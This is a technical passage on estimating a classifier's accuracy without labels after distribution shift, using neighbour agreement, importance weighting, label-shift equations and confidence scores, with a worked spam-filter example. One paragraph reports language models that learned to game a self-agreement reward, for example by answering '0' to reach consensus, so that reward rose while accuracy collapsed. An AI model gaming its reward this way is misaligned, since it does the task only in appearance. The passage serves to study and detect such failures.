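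A score based on neighbours can detect when a classifier splits a group of similar examples, which is how the density score of Saito and colleagues avoided a confidently wrong model. If adaptation had moved the whole group into the wrong class together, the score would not have detected the error.

Comparing predictions with the neighbours' recorded labels reveals a shared mistake, provided the labels are still valid. Only 5% of the newsletters' neighbours are labelled spam, so the estimate falls to the correct 73.5%. Without labelled examples from the same region, there is no way to check for a shared mistake, because the unlabelled inputs don't show which class a group belongs to.

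The extreme case is a classifier that predicts one class for every input. This can happen during test-time adaptation, where a deployed classifier keeps adjusting itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) tracked TENT, a method that makes a classifier's predictions more confident, on a stream of photographs with changing kinds of corruption. When the adaptation failed, accuracy fell while confidence rose, and the predictions concentrated on a few of the 100 classes.

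This failure does have a check without labels. One averages the predicted class probabilities over the batch and computes the entropy of that average. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when the classifier predicts all classes equally often overall, and it is zero when every prediction is the same class with full confidence. Lee and colleagues use it to correct an error estimate, which they multiply by

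(entropy of the average prediction / maximum entropy)⁻³.

If the entropy is half its maximum, the correction multiplies the estimated error by eight. It assumes that a working classifier predicts all classes about equally often, which is reasonable on their benchmarks but not on ordinary email. The spam filter's average probability of spam on its reference data is 18%, the true share, so the entropy is 68% of its maximum. The correction would more than triple the estimated error of a filter that is working as intended. It is safer to compare the predicted class shares with those on the reference data, and to treat a large difference only as a reason to investigate, because the true class frequencies may also have changed.

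### An embedding that groups by the wrong feature

Label agreement requires neighbours that resemble the input in features relevant to its label. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested this for ten models that convert microscope images of tissue into embeddings. Hospitals stain tissue differently and use different scanners, which changes how an image looks but not the disease it shows. The test used 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres.

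For each patch, they counted how many of the 50 nearest neighbours had the same cancer type and how many came from the same centre. The robustness index is the first total divided by the second. It was below 1 for nine of the ten models, so neighbours shared the centre more often than the cancer type. The index was 0.74 for Phikon-v2 and 1.2 for the best model, Virchow2. A simple classifier predicted the centre from Phikon-v2's embedding with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

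The mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier followed the same pattern. When it misclassified a patch, de Jong and colleagues checked which centres the neighbours that caused the error came from. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

The problem extends beyond these ten models. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later analysis of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, in which none was fully robust, though models trained on more data tended to be more robust. Standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings for the centre reduced the loss of accuracy between centres but did not remove it.

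An embedding that places patches with similar stains close together can still pass a test that predicts each reference example's label from the other examples. Within the reference data, a patch has neighbours from its own hospital with the same stain. A patch from a new hospital has none, so its nearest neighbours may be whichever cancers another hospital with similar stains contributed. A better test excludes all examples from the patch's own hospital as neighbours. If label agreement is then far from the measured accuracy, the estimate will probably also be wrong for a new hospital.

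The error is hardest to notice when the classifier uses the same embedding as the neighbour search. Suppose a change in message format moves half of the B messages into the region of the A messages. The filter classifies them as legitimate, as it does A messages, but only 30% of them are. Agreement is still high, because their nearest neighbours are A messages, 95% of which are legitimate.

| Part of the batch | Share | Right | Label agreement, same embedding | Label agreement, separate embedding |
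|---|---|---|---|---|
| A messages | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| B messages in their usual place | 25% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B messages among the A messages | 25% | 30% | 95% | 30% |
| Whole batch | 100% | 72.5% | 88.75% | 72.5% |

Label agreement gives the correct estimate when the embedding comes from a separate model that the new format doesn't affect. Computing the estimate with two embeddings is therefore a useful check, and a gap of 16 points between the estimates would be a clear warning. If both embeddings failed in the same way, the estimates would match and the check would miss the error.

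Another check is to pool the reference and deployment inputs and measure the share of each deployment input's neighbours that also come from deployment. In the unmodified spam example, with 1,000 reference and 1,000 deployment messages, the average share is 55% because B messages have become more common. A share near 100% would mean that the embedding separates the two sets almost completely, so the nearest reference examples would be too unlike the deployment inputs to be trusted.

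### Inputs with no close reference example

Label agreement always uses the k nearest reference examples, however far away they are. Suppose a tenth of the spam filter's batch is a new kind of message, C, and the rest is split equally between A and B. The filter labels every C message as spam, and the nearest reference examples to C messages are B messages. Label agreement therefore treats C as if it were B and estimates the accuracy at 81.25%. The true accuracy is between 74.25% and 84.25%, depending on how many C messages are spam.

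Distance to the neighbours reveals some shifts better than others. Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, used a general-purpose embedding to measure how far new photographs were from ImageNet's training images. Distance separated ObjectNet images from ImageNet images with an AUROC of 0.85. For ImageNet-V2, which is much closer to the original data, the AUROC was 0.59, not much better than guessing.

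Inputs can be easy to recognise as unfamiliar even when it is hard to tell which predictions on them are wrong. When Kazanskii and Kasianov discarded images without close neighbours, accuracy on the rest rose. For one classifier, the improvement averaged 45% of the maximum possible on ImageNet-V2 but only 21% on ObjectNet, where the images were easier to recognise as new. Distance can therefore justify reporting a range instead of a single estimate for unfamiliar inputs, and it can be used to reject predictions, but a short distance doesn't guarantee that the neighbours' labels apply.

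### Hubs, near-copies and rare classes

In an embedding with many dimensions, a few reference examples can be neighbours of a large share of all inputs. These examples are called hubs. For a deployment input u and a reference example x, the squared distance is

|u|² + |x|² − 2 u·x,

where |x| is the length of the vector x, measured from the centre of the data, and u·x is the dot product. The first term is the same for every reference example. The second is smaller for examples near the centre, which gives them an advantage with every input.

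If the d coordinates are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, |x|² varies between reference examples with a standard deviation of √(2d), and 2u·x varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about 2√d. Among 1,000 reference examples, about one has an |x|² three standard deviations, or 4.2√d, below average. This puts it among the ten nearest neighbours of roughly a quarter of all inputs, compared with 1% for the average example. It therefore provides more than 2% of the labels in the estimate, so an error in its label moves the estimate by up to that much.

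Hubs can be found without labels by counting how many deployment inputs have each reference example as a neighbour. With Kᵢ as that count, the estimate has about as much noise as one from

(Σ Kᵢ)² / Σ Kᵢ²

equally used labels. If 100 of 1,000 examples provide half of all neighbours, this number is 360, and the standard deviation of an estimate near 82.5% is about 2.0 points instead of 1.2. Subtracting the mean from all vectors and scaling them to length one removes this particular cause of hubs, because all values of |x|² are then equal.

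Near-copies also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Spammers send the same message thousands of times with small changes, and pathologists cut many patches from one slide. The dataset of de Jong and colleagues has ten patches per slide. Patches from the same slide share both cancer type and centre, so they count in both totals of the robustness index and pull it towards 1.

Near-copies raise the neighbour consistency score. A classifier that guesses at random between spam and legitimate, but gives near-copies the same answer, has a neighbour consistency of 50% on distinct messages. If half of the batch arrives in bursts of more than ten near-copies, those messages have only copies as neighbours, so their consistency is 100%. The score for the whole batch rises to 75%, although the accuracy is still 50%.

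For label agreement, copies in the reference data mainly add noise. If the 200 B messages in the spam filter's reference data come from only 20 campaigns with ten near-copies each, the standard deviation of their measured spam share is about 10 percentage points instead of 3. Copies also make the test on the reference data unreliable, because a removed message's nearest neighbours are its own copies. It then gets the right label even if the embedding is no use for messages from a new campaign. To check for this, one can look for neighbours at almost zero distance, then recompute the scores after keeping one message per campaign or excluding messages from the same campaign as neighbours.

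Nearest-neighbour agreement can hide errors on rare classes because common classes outnumber them. If 9,700 of 10,000 payments are certainly genuine and the other 300 fall in a risky region where 30% are fraud, a classifier that never flags fraud is right on 99.1% of them. A vote among 11 neighbours calls a risky payment fraudulent only about 8% of the time, so vote agreement is 99.8%, which overestimates accuracy. Label agreement is 99.1%, which is correct, but it doesn't show that the classifier misses all 90 frauds. Adding up the share of fraud labels among each payment's neighbours does show this, because it gives 300 × 0.3 = 90 expected frauds while the classifier flags none. This check works as long as the old labels are still valid.

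A class can also be too small for the chosen k. If the reference data contain only four cases of some type of fraud and k = 11, at most 4 of the 11 neighbours can belong to that type. Label agreement for a new case of this type is then at most 36%, even if the classifier recognises every such case. Computing the score for each class separately, and again with k = 1, shows whether this is happening.

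### Choosing and training models by agreement

A team that uses a score to choose between models tends to favour models whose scores are too high. For example, if 20 models are equally accurate and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the highest estimate will be about 3 points too high on average. The effect is smaller when the models are scored against the same reference labels, because their errors are then partly shared. It grows with the number of models, and it becomes severe if some of them score well without being accurate.

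Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, used different label-free scores to choose settings, such as the learning rate, for several adaptation methods. They then used the true labels to measure the accuracy of each chosen version. Among these methods, TENT trains a classifier to be confident, while AdaContrast trains it partly to give consistent predictions for altered copies of an input.

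| Method and test images | No adaptation | Best settings | Chosen by neighbourhood density | Chosen by consistency | Chosen by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 53.6% | 60.2% | 40.8% | 59.6% | 5.3% |
| TENT, corrupted ImageNet | 18.0% | 31.4% | 28.0% | 29.8% | 1.5% |
| AdaContrast, corrupted CIFAR-100 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 38.0% | 63.7% |
| AdaContrast, corrupted ImageNet | 18.0% | 33.3% | 31.8% | 3.9% | 33.3% |

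A score was worst at choosing settings for a method that already optimised a similar quantity. Confidence failed for TENT and consistency failed for AdaContrast, although each worked well for the other method. Neighbourhood density worked well for AdaContrast, but for TENT on CIFAR-100 it chose a version 13 points less accurate than the unadapted classifier.

A good result in one test didn't carry over to a longer one. When Cygert and colleagues ran the test data through the methods ten times in a row, the AdaContrast version chosen by density classified only 7.4% of ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with 36.2% for the unadapted classifier.

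In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) compared label-free scores on a million saved versions of models. They judged each score by its rank correlation with accuracy, giving more weight to models with a high score or a high accuracy, since a team deploys only the top model. Neighbourhood density did worst. In one task, its correlation was −0.82, so the versions with the highest density tended to be among the least accurate.

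This seems to contradict the good results that Saito and colleagues reported for the same score. The choice of candidate models may explain the difference. Saito and colleagues varied the length of training and one other setting, which took four or five values. Musgrave and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of settings for each method and task, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, so they probably had many more collapsed models, which can have a high density.

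Their most successful score, a kind of neighbourhood agreement, groups the embeddings into clusters and measures how well the clusters match the predicted classes. For the three best adaptation methods, the models it selected were on average only 2 to 3 points below the best available. But on one task that they describe as an outlier, adapting a digit classifier to digits with a different appearance, it selected versions of one method that averaged 22.0% accuracy. The classifier had 57.6% accuracy before adaptation.

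Adaptation can spoil an accuracy estimate even if nobody uses the estimate to choose anything. Lee and colleagues estimated the accuracy of classifiers adapted with TENT from their confidence, which TENT increases. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimation error was 6.3 points when they adapted a classifier to each kind of corruption separately, and 41.1 points when adaptation continued through 15 kinds in a row.

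Researchers have seen the same effect in language models that learn from agreement with themselves. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer serves as a pseudo-label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on mathematics problems first rose and later collapsed, at about the time the reward suddenly jumped. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reached a consensus by giving "0" as its final answer, even where its reasoning had been correct. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small model that answered 64 multiple-choice questions mostly settled on the same letter for all of them. A large enough bonus for exploring other answers prevented the collapse. All runs collapsed with a bonus at 80% of the predicted threshold, and none did at about 120%.

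Training on agreement can also work. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites a case in which it raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers on a mathematics benchmark from 66.4% to 85.2%. The paper attributes this to wrong majority answers pushing the model in a different direction on each question, so that their effects mostly cancel out, while the effects of correct answers add up. Training on true answers still gave better majority answers in the end. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models with extensive earlier training in a subject improved when rewarded for agreement, while others quickly reached a high reward but learned little that carried over to new problems.

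Several checks can catch a collapse. Even without labels, you can see whether a model gives identical answers to different questions or concentrates its predictions on a few classes. Judging a model by a score that its training didn't optimise also helps, as does keeping the unadapted model among the candidates. In Cygert and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the old labelled data was the only score without deployment labels that clearly separated collapsed models from working ones, although it usually didn't find the best settings. Choosing settings using 100 labelled deployment images came within about a point of the best settings in most cases.

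## Estimating accuracy by reweighting labelled data

Nearest-neighbour agreement in effect reweights the classifier's results on the reference data, with weights that come from counting neighbours. Other methods estimate the weights directly. Pollsters use similar weights when a sample contains too few young people, so that each young respondent counts for more.

### The importance-weighting identity

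Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the reference data, q(x) their density in deployment, and a(x) the probability that the classifier's prediction for x is right. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

deployment accuracy = ∫ q(x) a(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · a(x) dx.

With w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the right-hand side is the average of w(x) · 1[f(x) = y] over the reference data. This requires covariate shift, so that a(x) is the same in both datasets, and it requires p(x) to be above zero wherever q(x) is. The technique is called importance weighting. Chen, Goel and colleagues (2021) trace it in *Mandoline* to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

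In the spam example, these weights are 0.625 for A messages and 2.5 for B messages, the same as those from counting neighbours, so the estimate is again 82.5%. The weights can also be used to estimate any other average, such as the average loss from the filter's mistakes.

### Estimating the weights

With only two kinds of message, we can estimate p and q by counting. When inputs have many features, estimating p and q separately and dividing them tends to give poor ratios, so most methods estimate w directly. Chen and colleagues describe four of these methods.

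The most common way to estimate the weights is with a domain classifier, a second classifier trained to distinguish deployment inputs from reference inputs. If it gives x a probability d of coming from deployment, the weight is d/(1 − d), multiplied by the reference sample size divided by the deployment sample size. With 1,000 messages in each dataset, 500 of the 700 B messages come from deployment, so d is 5/7 and the weight is 2.5.

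Kernel mean matching weights the reference data so that the averages of many functions of the inputs match those in deployment. In the example, matching the average of one function is enough, because the weights only have to make B's share 50%.

Least-squares importance fitting looks for a function r(x) as close as possible to w(x) in squared error. Although w is unknown, the identity above turns the reference average of r·w into the deployment average of r, so

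reference average of (r − w)² = reference average of r² − 2 × deployment average of r + a constant.

Neither average requires labels. For B messages, the quantity to minimise is 0.2r² − 2 × 0.5r, which is smallest at r = 2.5.

The fourth method, KLIEP, chooses r so that the reweighted reference distribution is as close as possible to the deployment distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It does this by maximising the average of log r over the deployment inputs while keeping the average of r over the reference data at 1.

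All four give 0.625 and 2.5 here. On real data they differ, because each needs a model of how the ratio varies between inputs. Large weights are especially sensitive to errors in that model. If the domain classifier outputs 0.99 when it should output 0.98, the weight is 99 instead of 49.

### How many labels the weights leave

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, as hubs do, and the same formula measures the effect. With weights in place of neighbour counts, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same noise. For 800 A messages with weight 0.625 and 200 B messages with weight 2.5, it is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. An estimate from 640 equally weighted labels would have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The weighted estimate has a higher standard deviation, about 1.7 points, because the filter's results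 vary more on B messages, which have the larger weight, and the formula does not account for this.

The number falls quickly as the two datasets overlap less. In the next table, B makes up half of the deployment messages throughout, and only its share of the 1,000 reference messages changes.

| B messages in the reference data | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 |
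| 200 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
| 50 | 10 | 190 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |

Small shifts in many features can reduce the effective sample size as much as a large shift in one. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) proved in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* that, with the true weights and many examples, adding a feature cannot raise the effective sample size, which is then approximately n divided by the reference average of w². For a normally distributed feature whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, this is n · exp(−δ²). With 1,000 examples, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations gives an effective sample size of 914. If 50 independent features each shift by that much, the exponents add and the effective sample size falls to 11.

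If the bell curve instead widens in deployment to at least twice its reference variance, the average of w² is infinite, even though every deployment input could also have occurred in the reference data.

The effective sample size can be large even when the weights are wrong. For example, a domain classifier that has learned nothing gives every example the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000 and the estimate equals the old accuracy of 90%.

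### Clipping and self-normalisation

Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit, which reduces random error but biases the estimate towards the old accuracy. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 reference messages are B, so each B message has a weight of 50. The weighted estimate is right on average, but its standard deviation is about 7 points even if the number of B messages is fixed. With weights clipped at 10 and then rescaled, the standard deviation falls to about 2.5 points. But the average estimate rises to 90.8%, which is 8.3 points too high, because B now has a sixth of the total weight instead of half.

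Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights instead of by n. Without it, the estimate can exceed 100%. For example, if the reference sample happens to contain 220 B messages instead of 200, the estimate for a perfect filter is 103.8%. Dividing by the total of the weights gives 100%, but introduces a small bias that disappears as the sample grows.

Self-normalisation also hides missing coverage. The average of the true weights over the reference data equals the share of deployment inputs that the reference data cover. If a tenth of the deployment messages are of the new kind C and the rest are split equally between A and B, the weights average 0.9. The plain estimate is then 74.25%, as if the filter got every C message wrong. The self-normalised estimate is 82.5%, as if the filter were as accurate on C messages as on the others. Checking the average weight before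 normalising can reveal this gap, although some methods, including KLIEP, force that average to be 1.

### Weighting on chosen slices

Some features change completely without affecting the labels. For example, if every deployment message has a new footer that no reference message has, a ratio based on all features is zero for every reference message, so no estimate is possible. Leaving the footer out of the ratio solves the problem.

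Mandoline builds on this by having the user write slicing functions, which are yes-or-no rules that describe how the data may have changed, such as "the photo is blurry" or "the comment mentions women". It then estimates the weights from the outputs of these rules alone, using a version of KLIEP. Rules based on keywords make mistakes, so the user can also state how often each rule is right, and the method corrects for the errors.

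Chen and colleagues tested it on three tasks. The first was to label faces as male or female, and the share of blurry photos rose from 1% to 30%. The second was to find toxic comments, and the groups mentioned in them became more or less common. In the third, eight language models judged whether one sentence follows from another, first on one collection of sentences and then on a more varied one. The table gives estimation errors in percentage points.

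| Weights | Faces | Comments | Sentences, mean | Sentences, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Domain classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 17.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 14.6 |
| Least-squares fitting | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 | 16.0 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On faces, two of the standard methods were no better than leaving the data unweighted, which suggests their weights hardly differed from 1. Mandoline had an advantage in the first two tasks because its slices were the same properties the team had used to create the shift. When the team replaced the recorded labels for the comment groups with keyword rules, the error was still only 0.10 points. The sentence task is a better test because its slices were the model's predicted class and the uncertainty of its output. The error there was still 3.6 points on average.

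In a further experiment, the error of the accuracy estimate depended heavily on the choice of slices. The target was HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first. The second sentence failed to follow from the first in only 1.7% of such pairs in the original data, but in half of the pairs in HANS. Weighting on word overlap alone therefore gave an error of 16.9 points, because the probability of each label given that slice alone had changed. Adding three more groups of slices reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a domain classifier reduced it to 0.6. To make this possible, the team had moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the reference data. A team without deployment labels would see five different estimates and have no direct way to tell which was best.

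### Reweighting by class

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input. The weight of class y is its frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in the reference data. The deployment frequency is unknown, but *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) showed how to estimate it from the predictions of modern classifiers. Similar corrections had existed in epidemiology since the 1960s.

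Because the filter's rates within each class stay constant under label shift, it still marks 77.8% of spam and 7.3% of legitimate messages as spam. In deployment it marks 50% of all messages as spam. If s is the true share of spam, then

0.778 s + 0.073 (1 − s) = 0.50,

so s = 60.6%. The weights are 60.6/18 = 3.37 for spam and 39.4/82 = 0.48 for legitimate messages, and the estimated accuracy is

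0.606 × 77.8% + 0.394 × 92.7% = 83.7%.

With more classes, the same calculation becomes a system of linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of reference examples that belong to class j and that the classifier puts in class i. Let μ be the vector whose entry μᵢ is the share of deployment examples that the classifier puts in class i. The class weights are w = C⁻¹μ.

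The method needs reference examples of every class that occurs in deployment, and C must be invertible. C is not invertible for a filter that calls every message legitimate, because its predictions are the same whatever the share of spam. One can still evaluate such a filter by estimating the class frequencies with a different classifier. If a classifier is weak but C is still invertible, the estimate of s is noisier. With 1,000 deployment messages, the share marked as spam has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Dividing this by the difference between the two rates, 0.705, gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points for s. If the rates were 30% and 20%, it would be about 16 points.

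*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) also describes a soft version, which averages the predicted probabilities instead of counting predictions. It can work when the ordinary matrix has no inverse.

The equations sometimes show that label shift is the wrong assumption. If the filter marked only 5% of a large batch as spam, s would be −3%, which is impossible. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) suggests also checking whether different classifiers lead to the same class frequencies, as all usable classifiers should under label shift, apart from noise. Suppose a second filter marks 60% of spam and 10% of legitimate messages, and it marks 30% of the batch overall. Its equation gives 40% spam, far from the first filter's 60.6%, so the assumption is probably wrong. If the two estimates agreed, that would be weaker evidence for label shift, since both filters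 may rely on the same features.

Saerens and colleagues published an older alternative, an expectation-maximisation algorithm, in 2002. It adjusts each predicted probability to the current estimate of the class frequencies, averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new estimate, and repeats. In the spam example, the estimate settles at the same 60.6%, where a B message has a 94% probability of being spam and an A message 27%. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), Zhang, Batista and Kanhere note that this algorithm has outperformed the confusion-matrix method in earlier comparisons but needs correct probabilities for every class. Their method starts with the class shares among the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, adjusting each prediction to the shares so far before adding it to the count. It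 estimated class frequencies better than expectation-maximisation on two standard image datasets.

Other recent work moves from estimating class frequencies to estimating accuracy. *LEAP* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2025) solves for the whole table of true against predicted classes, so one calculation gives accuracy, precision and any other measure based on those counts. For the spam filter, the table would also show that 94% of the messages marked as spam are spam. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2025) derives an estimator for any average over the deployment data, including accuracy, that has the lowest possible variance in large samples within a broad class of estimators. *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2026) adds a measure of uncertainty to the accuracy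 estimate. Such a measure covers error under label shift but not the risk that the shift is of another kind.

*On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) tested an earlier version of LEAP under both kinds of shift. Under label shift, it had the best average rank of all the methods. With a logistic regression classifier on one very unbalanced dataset, its mean error was 3.1 points, compared with 32.6 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. When the shift was between film and business reviews, LEAP was no better overall than assuming unchanged accuracy.

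LEAP also failed under label shift when the classifier was poor. With a naive Bayes classifier on a dataset of yeast proteins, LEAP's error was 32.5 points, compared with 27.3 for assuming no change. Counting this classifier's predictions gave class frequencies that were wrong by 51 points on average, about what would be expected if it put every input in the same class.

### Population change mixed with data faults

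Both kinds of reweighting assume that the recorded inputs mean the same as before. Suppose half of the deployment messages are B, but a failed database lookup makes the spam filter treat a random 40% of all messages as A. The recorded mix is then 70% A and 30% B, so reweighting gives an estimated accuracy of 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% = 87.5%. But the filter classifies the affected B messages, which are 20% of the total, as legitimate, and only 30% of them are, so its true accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 74.5%.

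If the system logs which lookups failed, one can reproduce both changes in the reference data. The unaffected messages show that half of the batch is B, which gives the usual weights of 0.625 and 2.5. Applying the same fault to a random 40% of the reference messages and rerunning the filter gives an accuracy of 95% on A messages and 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54% on B messages. The weighted accuracy is therefore 74.5%, which is correct.

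Leest and colleagues proposed this method in October 2026, after showing that reweighting alone misestimates accuracy under a database fault. They define it for six faults: missing fields, failed joins between tables, outdated snapshots, delayed event streams, changed mappings from source data to features, and updates that change several features at once. They tested it on twelve tabular datasets with different populations, and on data that changed over time, including the music-streaming customers and a collection of loans. The population differences were real, but the researchers added the faults themselves. The table gives mean errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points.

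| Data and fault | No change assumed | Reweighting only | Fault reproduced only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve datasets, missing values | 3.38 | 2.55 | 2.69 | 1.70 |
| Twelve datasets, changed features | 3.32 | 2.42 | 2.66 | 1.62 |
| Customers, missing values | 13.45 | 4.87 | 12.32 | 2.95 |
| Customers, outdated data | 12.58 | 4.96 | 12.66 | 3.82 |
| Loans, missing values | 6.71 | 1.80 | 5.60 | 1.46 |
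| Loans, changed features | 8.63 | 2.80 | 5.44 | 1.44 |

Reproducing both changes gave the lowest error in every row. The advantage was less consistent for the F1 score. For loans with missing values, the error in F1 was 3.39 points with both changes and 2.90 points assuming no change.

The method can also estimate how much a repair would help, by comparing the weighted reference data with and without the fault. In a simulated twelve-week run with the customer data, a failed join affected many users in week 6, but repairing it would hardly have improved the classifier. Correcting a changed payment mapping would have helped more, so an alert based only on the number of affected records would have prioritised the wrong repair.

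These tests assumed that the team knew about every fault and had logged enough to reproduce each one. When four faults occurred together, the error grew with each one the team left out, but identifying a single fault was enough to make the estimate more accurate than plain reweighting. The method still assumes that p(y | x) is stable once the faults are accounted for. In week 8 of the simulated run, the share of customers who cancelled almost doubled and the classifier's performance fell sharply, even without the added faults. The estimate did not show the fall, and Leest and colleagues could not establish its cause.

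## Estimating accuracy from the classifier's confidence

Confidence methods start from the classifier's outputs on the deployment data, rather than from its results on the reference data as reweighting does. They can do this because the classifier's confidence in each prediction is an estimate of the probability that the prediction is right.

### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the mean confidence over the batch. For a calibrated classifier, averaging over all predictions gives

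accuracy = average of P(right | confidence) = average confidence.

In the first version of the deployment data, the spam filter's average confidence is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5%, which equals its true accuracy.

The confidences also show how much the accuracy of a batch should vary by chance. If mistakes are independent, the variance of the number of correct predictions is the sum of c(1 − c), where c is the confidence of each prediction. For 1,000 messages, this gives the accuracy a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 80.3% to 84.7%. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived valid intervals for average confidence and tested the method on simulated covariate shifts. It beat more complex estimators in many cases, but the ranking of the methods depended heavily on the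 case.

The estimate relies on the classifier being calibrated. Białek and colleagues proved that the estimate's error is at most the average gap between the confidence and the true probability of being right. In the second version of the deployment data, the average gap is 15 points, and the estimate is too high by exactly that amount. The true accuracy of 67.5% is far outside the interval above, which accounts only for chance variation. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, so the estimate is sometimes right even when the classifier is poorly calibrated.

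A classifier calibrated on the reference data can lose its calibration even under covariate shift. This happens in the earlier example if the filter has confidence 0.70 on both subkinds, B1 and B2. When B2 makes up more of B, only 40% of B messages are spam, but its confidence on them is still 0.70. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) describes such failures as frequent.

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) extends the idea to other measures. It uses the reference labels to convert each score into a calibrated probability of spam, then adds up the probabilities to get the expected number of each kind of result. Among 1,000 messages, the 500 that the filter marks as spam should include 350 real spam messages and 150 false alarms. The other 500 should include 25 missed spam messages. The estimated F1 score is therefore 2 × 350 / (2 × 350 + 150 + 25) = 0.80. The documentation for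 NannyML, a monitoring package that includes CBPE, describes the estimate as unbiased if the probabilities are calibrated and the method's other assumptions hold. In the second version, the probabilities are not calibrated, and the true F1 score is 0.55.

### Correcting for overconfidence

Neural networks are often overconfident even on data like their training data. Suppose the spam filter makes the same predictions as before but has confidence 0.99 on A and 0.90 on B. Its average confidence in the first version is then 94.5%, which is 12 points too high.

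The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a number T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes and a margin m between the logits, the confidence becomes 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)). A temperature of about 1.77 makes the filter's average confidence on the reference data match its 90% accuracy. The confidence falls to 0.93 on A and 0.78 on B, and the estimate for the deployment data falls to about 85%. This estimate is still too high because the filter is more overconfident on B than on A, and one temperature can't correct both.

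Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed using only the change in confidence. Their difference of confidences (DoC) is the average confidence on the reference data minus the average confidence in deployment. The simplest version subtracts it from the known accuracy:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (reference confidence − deployment confidence).

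This gives 90 − (97.2 − 94.5) = 87.3% for the overconfident filter. The estimate is still too high because accuracy falls by 7.5 points while confidence falls by only 2.7.

A second version fits a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. This requires several shifted datasets with labels, which Białek and colleagues made by repeatedly resampling the reference data. In the spam example, every extra percentage point of B lowers confidence by 0.09 points and accuracy by 0.25 points. The line therefore has a slope of about 2.8, and the estimated accuracy is 82.5%, which is correct.

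Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on artificially corrupted images and applied it to six natural shifts, such as sketches and frames from videos. The table gives the mean error for 12 networks trained on ImageNet.

| Estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy assumed unchanged | 23 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 |
| DoC without a fitted line | 7.2 |
| DoC with a fitted line | 5.0 |

They also tried several measures of the distance between datasets, each with its own fitted line. Most beat average confidence on new kinds of artificial corruption, but none did on the natural shifts. Good results on corrupted images are therefore weak evidence that any of these methods works on natural shifts.

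DoC estimated accuracy poorly on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they fool a classifier. Its error was 38.9 points with a line fitted on corrupted images and 29.3 points with one fitted on other natural shifts. Garg and colleagues found a similar problem when the classes contained new subtypes of animals. A line fitted on the old subtypes cut DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but their own method had an error of 10.2 points without using any labelled data from shifted distributions.

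### Average thresholded confidence

That method is average thresholded confidence (ATC), published in 2022. It counts predictions above a confidence threshold as right and the others as wrong:

1. Choose the threshold t so that the share of reference examples with confidence below t equals the error on the reference data.
2. Estimate the deployment accuracy as the share of deployment inputs with confidence of at least t.

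ATC can use the negative entropy of the class probabilities instead of the highest class probability. Negative entropy is higher when the probability is concentrated on fewer classes.

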